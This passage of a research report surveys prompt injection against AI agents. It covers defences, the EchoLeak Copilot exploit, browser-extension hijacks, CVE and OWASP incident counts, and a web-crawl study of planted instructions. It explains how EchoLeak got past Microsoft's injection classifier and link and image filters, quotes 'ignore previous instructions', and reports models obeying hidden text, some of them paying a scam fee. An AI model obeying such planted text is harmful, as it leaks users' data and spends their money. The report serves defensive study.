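*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a permission system. The agent's model reads the user's request before opening anything else and drafts rules about which websites, files and commands the task needs. The user can edit the rules before confirming them. Software then checks every tool call against these rules and against fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on reading stored login keys. It allows the call, blocks it, or asks the user when no rule applies. Planted text can't influence rules the model has already written, but the model can still write bad ones. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models wrote less precise rules.

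Attacks on undefended models succeeded at most 6.2% of the time on AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, so ClawGuard had little to stop. Attacks inside skill files, which are reusable instructions that teach an agent a procedure, were much more effective. Averaged over five models, 56.7% of these attacks failed without ClawGuard and 86.7% failed with it. On GPT-5.4, ClawGuard cut their success rate from 29.8% to 6.0%. The attacks that still succeeded distorted the agent's work. One told the agent to skip its review of certain websites and give them a high score, which required no forbidden tool call.

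The agent kept 87.4% of its normal task completion when testers refused every request for approval, and 95.1% when they allowed up to three approvals per task. The security tests also refused every request, so their results should be compared with the 87.4% figure. The benchmark attacks weren't adapted to ClawGuard, so its scores may not hold against attacks that are, just as the near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues re-tested did not.

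### Making an attack take more tries

None of these defences reliably stops a determined attacker, but they still make attacks harder. The median successful attack on GPT-5 Mini took 58 attempts without a defence and 110 with MELON. Many attackers will give up long before that. In a public challenge that Willison (2026) described in June, about 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody got it to leak its secrets. They averaged three emails each, whereas successful LLMail-Inject teams typically needed hundreds against the LLM judge. Willison still advises against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

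A company can guard against that danger with a permission limit and use the measured defences against attacks the limit doesn't stop. For the manager's assistant, the company could allow mail only to colleagues, and use spotlighting and training to lower the chance that the supplier's email distorts the report to Dana. It can also run slower checks only when an agent that has read outside text is about to send, delete or pay for something. Agents do these things far less often than they read documents, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt staff much less often than if every document were checked.

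An attacker who has to send hundreds of emails to one company gives its staff many chances to notice the attack. The company loses some of this advantage if it relies on a detector that anyone can download, because the attacker can practise on a private copy and send only the email that works.

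## Disclosed vulnerabilities and counts of incidents

Almost all the attacks described so far took place in simulations or contests. Security researchers also look for injection flaws in released products, and they usually report them privately so that the vendor can fix them before they become public. Such a report shows that an attack worked on a real product with its defences switched on, but rarely that anyone used the attack on a victim.

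### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, answers questions by searching the user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a stranger could steal data through it by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Its CVE, the public identifier for one specific vulnerability, is CVE-2025-32711.

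The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the email could discuss a subject such as onboarding or leave of absence. When the employee later asked Copilot about that subject, the search step found the email and added it to the model's input. The attacker only had to guess a topic that staff would eventually ask about, which is much easier than guessing the wording of a question. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume an attacker who can send the company emails or documents, so a shared file from a supplier might also have worked.

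Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch planted instructions. The researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI. That wording also fit the email's disguise as ordinary business correspondence.

Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. Cybersecurity Dive's list of this data included chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint. A single attack would probably have taken only some of it, because Aim described the target as the most sensitive data in the model's current input.

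Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the planted instruction made it add an image to its answer, with the stolen data written into the image's web address. The program displaying the answer fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft also had safeguards against this. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and another stopped the program from loading images from unapproved sites. The researchers found a kind of link that the first safeguard missed, and an approved Microsoft service that would forward the request. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

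Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used a prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. However, Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short blog post on Aim's findings, describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the earlier attack, the model puts private data into a link and the user has to click it, whereas EchoLeak works without a click. The only people known to have taken data with EchoLeak are the researchers who demonstrated it.

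### Five months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, and both companies kept it quiet until June. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. Microsoft had first tried to block the attack's pathways in each affected application, but this failed, partly because the model behaved so unpredictably. It installed the final fix on its own servers in May. On 11 June, the day Aim published its account, Microsoft published an advisory telling customers they didn't need to do anything. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the delay was on the "very high side" for a flaw of this kind.

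The delay makes sense if David C is right that nobody can repair the underlying weakness. Microsoft could not issue a patch that stopped the model from following instructions in emails, so it had to find and block the routes by which data could leave. Reddy and Gujral report that its changes included removing some links and images from external emails and adding an option to keep external messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. The option gives strong protection but makes Copilot less helpful, since many useful emails are external.

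They also recommend marking outside text, much as spotlighting does. Marking might have stopped the email Aim wrote, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks often defeat spotlighting, so blocking the routes by which data can leave would do more against future attacks.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that Aim's report allowed the company to fix the problem "before our customers were impacted". Gruss said that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently, but he also knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted them. The lack of reports from customers is weak evidence, because the attack was designed so that they would not notice it. Microsoft was better placed to check, since in the full version of the attack the stolen data passed through one of its own services. The evidence that EchoLeak harmed nobody is therefore reasonable but incomplete.

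### Browser agents and a second Copilot flaw

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. The attacks ranged from hijacking a browser assistant to poisoning an agent's memory. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents them as four versions of one flaw, but the browser case doesn't fit that description very well.

Researchers at Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in the user's browser. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it never checked whether a click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could therefore fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had let Claude act without asking first, because Claude would then read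 this data silently.

In this attack, Claude carries out a task that Anthropic wrote, not an instruction planted by an attacker, and has no reason to refuse it. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would be vulnerable, but a programmer could fix the vulnerable extension by making it reject fake clicks. The attacker also has to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer, which is much harder than sending an email. As with EchoLeak, an outsider can use an assistant's access to private data.

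*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) describes malicious extensions that could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. Someone keeping count could record this as one technique or as five vulnerable products.

Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* that other researchers tested seven AI browsers and could trick four into handing over personal data. This is a share of products, not of attempts, so it can't be compared with the attack success rates in earlier sections.

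Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw in August 2026. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public monitor of AI incidents, describes a vulnerability that let attackers run prompts without the user's consent, take data from connected applications and leave lasting entries in the assistant's memory. The flaw came to light through Copilot's answers when someone questioned it. Because of the memory entries, the attack could outlast its original source, as in Greshake and colleagues' pirate example, which makes it worse than EchoLeak in that respect.

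### How a report becomes a CVE

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the vendor. Many large vendors can assign CVE numbers for their own products, so the vendor often decides whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability. If it agrees that it does, it reserves a number, works on a fix, and then publishes a record that names the product and describes the problem. Other bodies add assessments later.

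According to EchoLeak's record, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Microsoft reserved the flaw's identifier on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high).

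Both scores come from the same formula, version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for how much damage it does. If the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw, it multiplies the sum by 1.08:

damage contained: score = ease + damage

damage spreads: score = 1.08 × (ease + damage)

The National Vulnerability Database and Microsoft both rated the ease of attack at 3.9, since the attack works over a network and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim. The database rated the damage at 3.6 and judged that it stayed within Copilot, so its overall score was 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could also alter some data. It therefore rated the damage at 4.7, and its overall score was 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), which rounds up to 9.3.

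Most of the gap comes from whether the harm is judged to spread beyond Copilot. If Microsoft had changed only that rating, the score would have been 8.6. The rating is hard to settle for an assistant because someone's mailbox could count as part of Copilot or as a separate thing that Copilot can read. Microsoft treated it as separate, which seems the better answer, since an employee who loses confidential files has lost something that existed before Copilot did.

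The record is a poor guide to whether anyone is still at risk. It lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected without giving a version, because the service runs on Microsoft's servers and has no version that customers can look up and replace. GCVE also shows an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which forecasts whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 the estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier on the only servers that ran the service. An administrator who ranked vulnerabilities by this estimate would therefore put EchoLeak near the top, although it requires no action from them.

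### Flaws that never get a number

That mismatch helps explain why many injection flaws have no CVE. The CVE system developed around software that customers install, and was used mainly to tell them which version to replace. When the vendor runs the service and repairs it centrally, a public record doesn't help customers protect themselves, and it may embarrass the vendor. EchoLeak's record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", so such flaws can get a CVE, but whether a particular one does depends largely on the vendor.

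A vendor may also decide that the behaviour is expected. A CVE identifies a specific flaw, but a model's tendency to follow planted text is a general weakness shared by every product built on that model. The more an injection relies on this tendency alone, the harder it is to describe as a vulnerability in one product. Suppose a chatbot reads the travel page on the company wiki and ends its answers with "Have a pleasant journey." The vendor could reasonably reply that language models sometimes do this and that its documentation warns customers to check their sources. EchoLeak, by contrast, involved specific mistakes, including the link that one safeguard missed and the approved service that passed on the request.

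CVE records also leave out agents that companies build for their own use. If a thief stole all the claims held by the expenses chatbot described in the first section, the employer might have to tell its staff or a regulator, but there would be no product to list in a CVE record.

A vendor can pay a bug bounty to someone who reports a valid flaw without assigning a CVE or publishing an advisory. The payment is good evidence that the vendor took the report seriously, but a count based on vulnerability databases would miss a flaw handled this way.

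A new EU law may help only a little. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that this duty targets different risks from those that most worry AI security specialists. A flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers found before any known attacker did, would probably not have to be reported.

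### OWASP's 7,714 incidents

Estimating how common these attacks are requires adding up imperfect records. The software security organisation OWASP tried this for the 2026 edition of its top-ten list, published in August (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement, but for this one the project's leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents.

The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson. Classifiers identified 6,639 records, or 86%, as detailed enough to sort by type of risk. Wilson said that, for the first time in three years, the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

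Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the result and incidents one quarter, because the leaders didn't want one unusual year to override the judgment of people who do this work. Prompt injection came first for the third time running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

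| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Votes compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Votes put it much higher |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (too much power to act) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Incidents put it much higher |

Invented scores show how much the weighting can matter. In this example, injection scores 95 out of 100 in the vote and 10 on incidents, while another risk scores 60 and 90. Injection ranks higher, by 73.75 to 67.5, if votes count for three quarters of the total, but lower, by 52.5 to 75, if votes and incidents count equally. The order reverses when the votes' share falls below about 70%. Injection's first place in the OWASP ranking therefore mainly reflects what practitioners fear. They may well be right, but a company shouldn't cite the ranking as proof that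 injection causes more harm than anything else on the list.

Missing the top ten doesn't mean that injection incidents were few, either. If each of the 6,639 incidents went into a single category, the eleventh-largest category could hold anywhere from none to 603 of them.

### Defended, unrecorded or rare

In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's leaders attribute the low count to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." They add that the count understates the risk. Invicti, which sells security testing, accepts this explanation for the low count in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

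Another possible explanation is that successful attacks are rare. This overlaps with OWASP's explanation more than its wording suggests, because defences that stop most attacks would also make successful ones rare. If OWASP is right, incidents would rise sharply if companies relaxed their defences, but the change would make less difference at first if attacks are rare because few criminals have tried them or because ordinary phishing is easier.

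A simplified account of a harm database helps to separate the possibilities:

recorded cases = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes recorded

Ten cases in the database could come from 1,000 attempts, if 1% succeeded and every success was recorded, or from 100,000 attempts with the same success rate, if 99% of the successes went unrecorded. Better defences lower the success rate, while silence about incidents lowers the share of successes recorded, and readers can't tell from the total alone which has happened.

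Researchers can add a flaw to a vulnerability database before anyone exploits it, so a low count there needs a different explanation from a low count of attacks. OWASP's explanation, defensive work by security teams, can account for a shortage of victims much more easily than a shortage of CVEs. If hundreds of teams are working hard on prompt injection, they should be finding more flaws to report, which could raise the number of CVEs. CVEs for SQL injection also keep appearing as researchers find it in new products, even though programmers have known how to prevent it for decades.

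The evidence on defences is mixed as well. Anthropic's safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have worked on its Opus 4.8 browser agent, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed most of the published defences they retested. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If he is right, detection is unlikely to explain a low count of incidents, though limits on what agents may do could still be preventing damage.

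EchoLeak is firmer evidence that prompt injections can be hard to find in vulnerability records. Microsoft's one-sentence public description calls the flaw "AI command injection", and the title calls it an information disclosure vulnerability. Anyone searching the description for "prompt injection" would miss the best-known example of it. A classifier using only the title could reasonably put it under disclosure of sensitive information.

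One incident can fit several categories. Reddy and Gujral matched each step of EchoLeak to an earlier edition of OWASP's list and used five of its ten categories: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, disclosure of sensitive information and overreliance. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while most of the other categories describe what goes wrong afterwards. People who record incidents usually know the damage before they know the cause, and sometimes never learn the cause. Some of the incidents that support the second and third places on OWASP's list may therefore have begun with a planted instruction. How many were counted this way depends on how the classifiers treated records that fit several categories.

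Misinformation would probably account for more entries in a harm database than prompt injection, even if each successful injection did far more damage. A chatbot can give a wrong answer without any attacker, and the person who relied on it can often see the mistake, whereas an injection needs an attacker and, as in EchoLeak, may give the victim no sign that anything happened.

Some errors inflate the count. The OECD's monitor labels the August 2026 Copilot flaw an "incident", meaning that harm has happened, rather than a "hazard", which might lead to harm. Software assigned the label, with the explanation that someone had demonstrated the vulnerability and that this indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". By that standard EchoLeak would also be an incident, although it has no known victims. A database that follows this practice counts researchers' successful demonstrations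 together with criminals' attacks, so an increase in research could look like an increase in crime.

Under-recording is the best supported of the three explanations for why vulnerability databases list so few injection flaws. Vendors have little need to publish many of these flaws and may describe the rest in other terms. It is still unclear why few cases with actual victims are publicly known. Attacks may be rare or may go unnoticed, and OWASP's explanation that defences are responsible remains a plausible guess. Researchers can learn about the number of attempts, the first term in the formula, without waiting for victims to come forward, by searching web pages for instructions that attackers have already planted.

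## Measurements of injections on the live web

A search of the web can count planted instructions, but an instruction does no damage until an agent reads it, obeys it and causes harm by doing so. In the style of the earlier formula for incident records,

cases of harm = planted texts × times agents read each one × share of readings that lead to obedience × share of those that cause harm

Most published counts measure only how many pages contain injections, not how often agents read them. Planted pages do no harm if no agent visits them, but agents might read a single page thousands of times if it ranks high for a popular question.

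### 285 hosts in 24.8 million

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. It covers about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as www.example.com).

The researchers began with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers, company reports and published demonstrations. They then replaced the main words with alternatives, such as "forget" for "ignore" or "commands" for "instructions", until they had 3,963 phrases. Their software searched each page for all of them in a single pass and found 27,860 matches.

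A match alone is weak evidence of an attack, because tutorials about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches, inspected examples in context, and checked the remaining unclear cases individually. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends before the page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there.

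They confirmed 12,075 instances in the crawl, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages. Matches appeared on 999 hosts, but only 285 had a confirmed instruction. About one host in 87,000 and one page in 124,000 contained a confirmed instruction, so the earlier example of a company with one planted document in 100,000 was close to the rate on the open web.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, which index servers connected to the internet, including some that no web page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts. The additional instances help describe the injections people plant, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only records that matched their phrases.

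### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases instead of using a trained detector because running a model on a billion pages would have taken too much computing power. A detector with the 1% false-alarm rate from the earlier example would also have flagged about 12 million harmless pages in this crawl.

However, the search can find only wording that is on its list. It would probably miss the line on the company wiki that tells assistants to end with "Have a pleasant journey", because that line doesn't tell them to ignore anything. It would also miss a web page worded like the EchoLeak email, which was addressed to an employee and never mentioned AI. The search can miss instructions in other languages, in disguised spelling or inside images, as well as text that a site shows to AI agents but not to Common Crawl's software.

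The 285 hosts are therefore a minimum, and probably not a representative sample. Filters also look for the best-known phrases, so skilled attackers have good reason to avoid them, and the search is more likely to catch amateurs.

Some of the study's other findings also depend on the choice of search phrases. The researchers found that 99% of the instructions were meant to replace the model's current task, but many of the search phrases were ways of saying that. They also sorted the instructions into 363 templates, groups of texts that share most of their words, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of all instances. People evidently copy each other's wording, but the search phrases were also variations on a few patterns, which would make the results look more alike than planted instructions really are.

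These texts may come from far fewer people than there are hosts. One template, an order to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half the total. A header named X-LLM appeared on 1,017. The two figures are so close that they are probably counts of the same text, which a single company or piece of software may have added to every site it runs.

### Site owners against scrapers

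The researchers grouped the instructions by meaning and then judged by hand what each group was for:

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly with junk output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
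| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because an instruction could have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the next two rows as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must appear in both of the first two rows. Much of the "offensive" text is therefore on sites that also try to protect their content. One example, which seems to come from an annoyed site owner rather than a criminal, tells AI systems to return random numbers and declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

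Other site owners use injections to detect AI systems. Some job adverts ask any AI system writing an application to begin it with a phrase that reveals the applicant used AI. A few sites tell the agent to request a particular web address, so that the owner's server records the visit. The researchers found 598 such instructions on 18 hosts. These owners may know how often real agents obey planted text, which researchers can't learn from an archive.

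Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026 and found similar motives. Hidden text on one site was a prank instructing assistants to change their tone. On another, it instructed them to add useful context to their summaries, and on a third it was meant to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Only a few of the instructions were meant to steal data, and the example Google shows was a site owner's experiment.

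Site operators had written 81% of the instructions in the crawl. Another 18% came from people posting things like job adverts on someone else's platform, and 2% came from comments and other user contributions. That 2% was spread across 81 of the 285 hosts, and it is the closest match to the travel page on the company wiki, where a visitor adds an instruction to a site that readers have reason to trust. Forty-eight instructions promoted a job candidate, like the hidden line in a CV in David C's example.

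### Hidden from whom

About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and data meant for search engines. The researchers loaded the pages containing the rest and found that styling hid most of the instructions that were still there. They classified nearly 88% of the 15,387 instances as invisible to readers and 236 as visible. Most of the others had disappeared before the researchers loaded the pages.

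This is weaker evidence of deceit than it sounds. A header is a normal place to put a message for software, and a site owner who wants to address crawlers has no reason to show the message to people. The tests for concealment were also broad, counting text whose contrast with its background was below 4.5 to 1, which many people can still read, and text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a reader may be able to scroll to.

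A header also hides text from many agents. Headers held 7,887 instructions, just over half of the total, and these never reach the model if the software passes it only the words of a page.

The crawl captured both long-standing and short-lived instructions. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction. But about a third of the instructions in ordinary page content had disappeared by January 2026, three months after the crawl, often because a listing had expired or a form had changed.

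Planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. Agents probably visit popular sites more often, so the share of pages they read that contain a planted instruction may be even lower than one in 124,000. An attacker who chooses a subject carefully could still reach the agents that search for it.

### 5,200 attempts at a summary

To test whether models obey such text, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text with all markup removed, the HTML code, a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and the raw response, including headers. The researchers read all 5,200 answers by hand.

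| Form of the page | Runs that obeyed | Runs that failed | Obeyed, leaving out failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The three smallest models followed the injected instructions most often, in 8% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all forms and models, the instructions were followed in about 80 of the 5,200 runs.

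The researchers think that markup helps because it shows the model that an instruction was in a comment or an invisible box. Without the markup, the instruction looks like an ordinary sentence. They also warn that many pages in HTML or raw form were too long for some models, which gave no usable answer and so could not follow the instruction. Judging by the last column, this seems to explain only a little of the difference. The effect could still be larger, because small models were the most likely both to follow injected instructions and to fail on long pages.

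The plain-text runs have the opposite problem with instructions in headers, because reducing a page to its words would also have removed those instructions. If some of the 100 were in headers, the models never read them in these runs, and they obeyed more than 3.9% of the instructions they did read.

These rates also don't describe an average page with a planted instruction, because each distinct instruction counted once, however many pages carried it. The models only had to write a summary and had no tools to misuse, and the strongest one tested, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the best. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it, for instance by switching to German as instructed. Software that relies on the model to report suspicious text would have raised an alarm in those runs without stopping the model from complying.

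The rates are low partly because the people who wrote these texts put little effort into them. Most wrote one fixed sentence for every possible reader, whereas the contestants and automated attacks described earlier kept adjusting their text until it worked on a particular model.

### What five companies counted

Technology and security companies published their own measurements in 2026. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March. Google's search followed in April, as did Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post for the security company Forcepoint. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* and Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* came out in July.

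| Source | What it counted | Out of what | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 22 techniques, 12 example cases, shares by purpose | Pages seen by its own systems, total not given | Web filtering, a secure browser, AI security |
| Google | Kinds of planted text, and a 32% rise in malicious ones | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | AI models, including Gemini |
| Sewani | 10 pages | Public pages matching four phrases, total not given | Security software that blocks harmful addresses |
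| Zscaler | 2 campaigns, and the behaviour of 26 models | No total for the campaigns | Cloud security |
| Check Point Research | Long malicious prompts, up about fivefold | Prompts seen by its own product, total not given | AI security |

Four of the five sell protection against the attack they describe, and Google has an interest in showing that Gemini is well protected. Their findings may still be right, and they have access to data that outside researchers don't. But most of the reports leave out the totals needed to judge the size of the problem.

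Unit 42 found that 28.6% of the cases it detected aimed at irrelevant output, 14.2% at destroying data and 9.5% at getting past an AI content moderator. The sample size can't be inferred from these percentages, since 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21 would give almost the same figures as 600, 300 and 200 out of 2,100. The academic count differs greatly, with commands to delete data and similar orders making up about 1% of instances. Unit 42 also classed 37.8% of delivery methods as plainly visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 visible instances in 15,387. These gaps probably come from different collections of pages and different definitions, so neither set of shares describes the web as a whole.

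Unit 42's list of techniques is more useful than its percentages, because one good example is enough to show that somebody uses a technique. Many of its examples come from one scam advert for "military" glasses, whose author hid 24 versions of an instruction to approve the advert, apparently to fool an AI system that screens adverts. Unit 42 considers this the first reported case of its kind but knows of no confirmed success against a working screening system.

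Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's apparent intent. A hidden comment that tells an agent to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even with no sign that any agent has read it. Unit 42's article itself opens with a harmless instruction to AI agents, asking them to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

Google reports a 32% rise in planted web text between November 2025 and February 2026, the only trend given in these reports. It doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive also varies in size from month to month. Growth from 2 billion to 2.64 billion pages would produce the same increase even if planted text had become no more common, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for this. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely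 filling up" with traps for agents, but one percentage is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Google also found little sophistication and few signs that attackers had adopted the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025. Because Google first selected pages by popular phrases, it could have missed injections with other wording, as could Khodayari and colleagues. Its findings are therefore good evidence only about people who use well-known wording.

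Sewani presents all ten of his examples as attacks, but several read like notices or jokes by the sites' owners. One cites copyright and includes a request for a poem about corn. Another contains instructions to credit the author and repeat the word "cows". A third contains a request for an API key (a password for software), but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Sewani takes the shared wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools, but copying a well-known phrase would explain it just as well. Khodayari and colleagues saw far more repetition and found no evidence of coordination.

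Unit 42's report also includes one of Sewani's more serious examples, a hidden request to send $5,000 by PayPal. A page selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's reports. Combining the companies' lists would count some sites twice.

Check Point Research's measurement is closer to the second term of the formula, since it covers text on its way to a model. Long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* reports this under the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". But the company measured how long the prompts were, not where they came from. Injections in documents tend to be long, but a user can also paste a long jailbreak into a chatbot, and an injection on a web page can be a single line.

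The 1% is also hard to interpret, because a detector that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 100 would report about 1% even if there were no attacks. False alarms at a constant rate wouldn't explain a fivefold rise, but new customers or a change in the detector could.

### From a planted page to a payment

Press coverage and marketing often don't distinguish between planting an instruction and harming someone with it. A Forcepoint marketing page calls Sewani's ten examples "working attacks", though he doesn't show that any agent obeyed them. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks "being executed against production AI systems", though both had reported only text on web pages.

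Zscaler also tested whether agents would follow injected instructions. The first campaign it tested used a site that posed as documentation for a Python code library. Text hidden from human readers told agents that they could fix a software error by buying a $3 licence key. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Four models paid: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

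Four in 26 is about 15%, far above the rates in the summary trials, and the design of the scam may explain much of the difference. A small fee for a key looks like part of the user's task, particularly to an agent with permission to spend, while a request to ignore all instructions and print random numbers is unrelated to it. The 15% can't be used as the campaign's success rate, because Zscaler gives one outcome per model on one site, and nobody knows which models the real visitors used.

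In the second campaign, a fake site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the official site. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the other sources left out the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given only the fake. Checking a doubtful site against a known address would therefore give an agent some protection from this trick.

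Zscaler says its tests show "measurable real-world impact", but no real agent is known to have paid. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the first site had received amounts larger than the site asked for, so Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The site also offers the licence to human visitors, so a payment of the right amount could have come from either an agent or a person.

### Tools for sale

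Criminals evidently expect to make money from some of these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that members of closed criminal forums discuss indirect injection and are developing, refining and advertising tools for it. Some sellers charge by subscription, according to Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks, but the forum posts it describes may reveal an intention before anyone has planted a page that a web search could find.

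An advert for an injection tool shows that a seller hopes to find buyers, but not that the tool works. Check Point Research describes an earlier criminal market for chatbots without safety rules, which grew and then shrank as customers found the products technically weak. Buyers could find injection tools weak too. Criminals also sell ready-made instruction files that remove the safety rules of AI coding agents. These are jailbreaks rather than injections, because the buyer loads the file into an agent they already control.

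According to Proofpoint, the techniques on offer include placing instructions in calendar invitations and in attacks spread through online adverts. Archives of public web pages don't include people's calendars, so searches like those of Google and Khodayari and colleagues will not detect whether criminals adopt the calendar method.

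## Catalogues that name and number new techniques

People who study prompt injection often describe the same attack in different words, which is one reason EchoLeak's public record is hard to find. A technique catalogue is a maintained list that names, defines and usually numbers ways of attacking AI systems. If Microsoft had put a catalogue number in EchoLeak's record, anyone searching for that number would have found the record.

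OWASP's top-ten list has a single entry for prompt injection, which is enough for ranking broad risks but puts EchoLeak in the same category as a prank on a web page. Other catalogues divide injection much more finely, though not all in the same way.

### What an ATLAS entry contains

The US non-profit research organisation MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that complements ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as gaining access or stealing data. Techniques are the methods for achieving those goals, and some have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also includes case studies, each of which breaks one attack down into the techniques it used.

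Each technique has a number, a description and a creation date. The number is useful because MITRE sometimes changes the name. The technique now called "AI Agent Tool Invocation", for instance, used to be "LLM Plugin Compromise". Prompt injection has four entries:

| Number | Name | What it covers | Created | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
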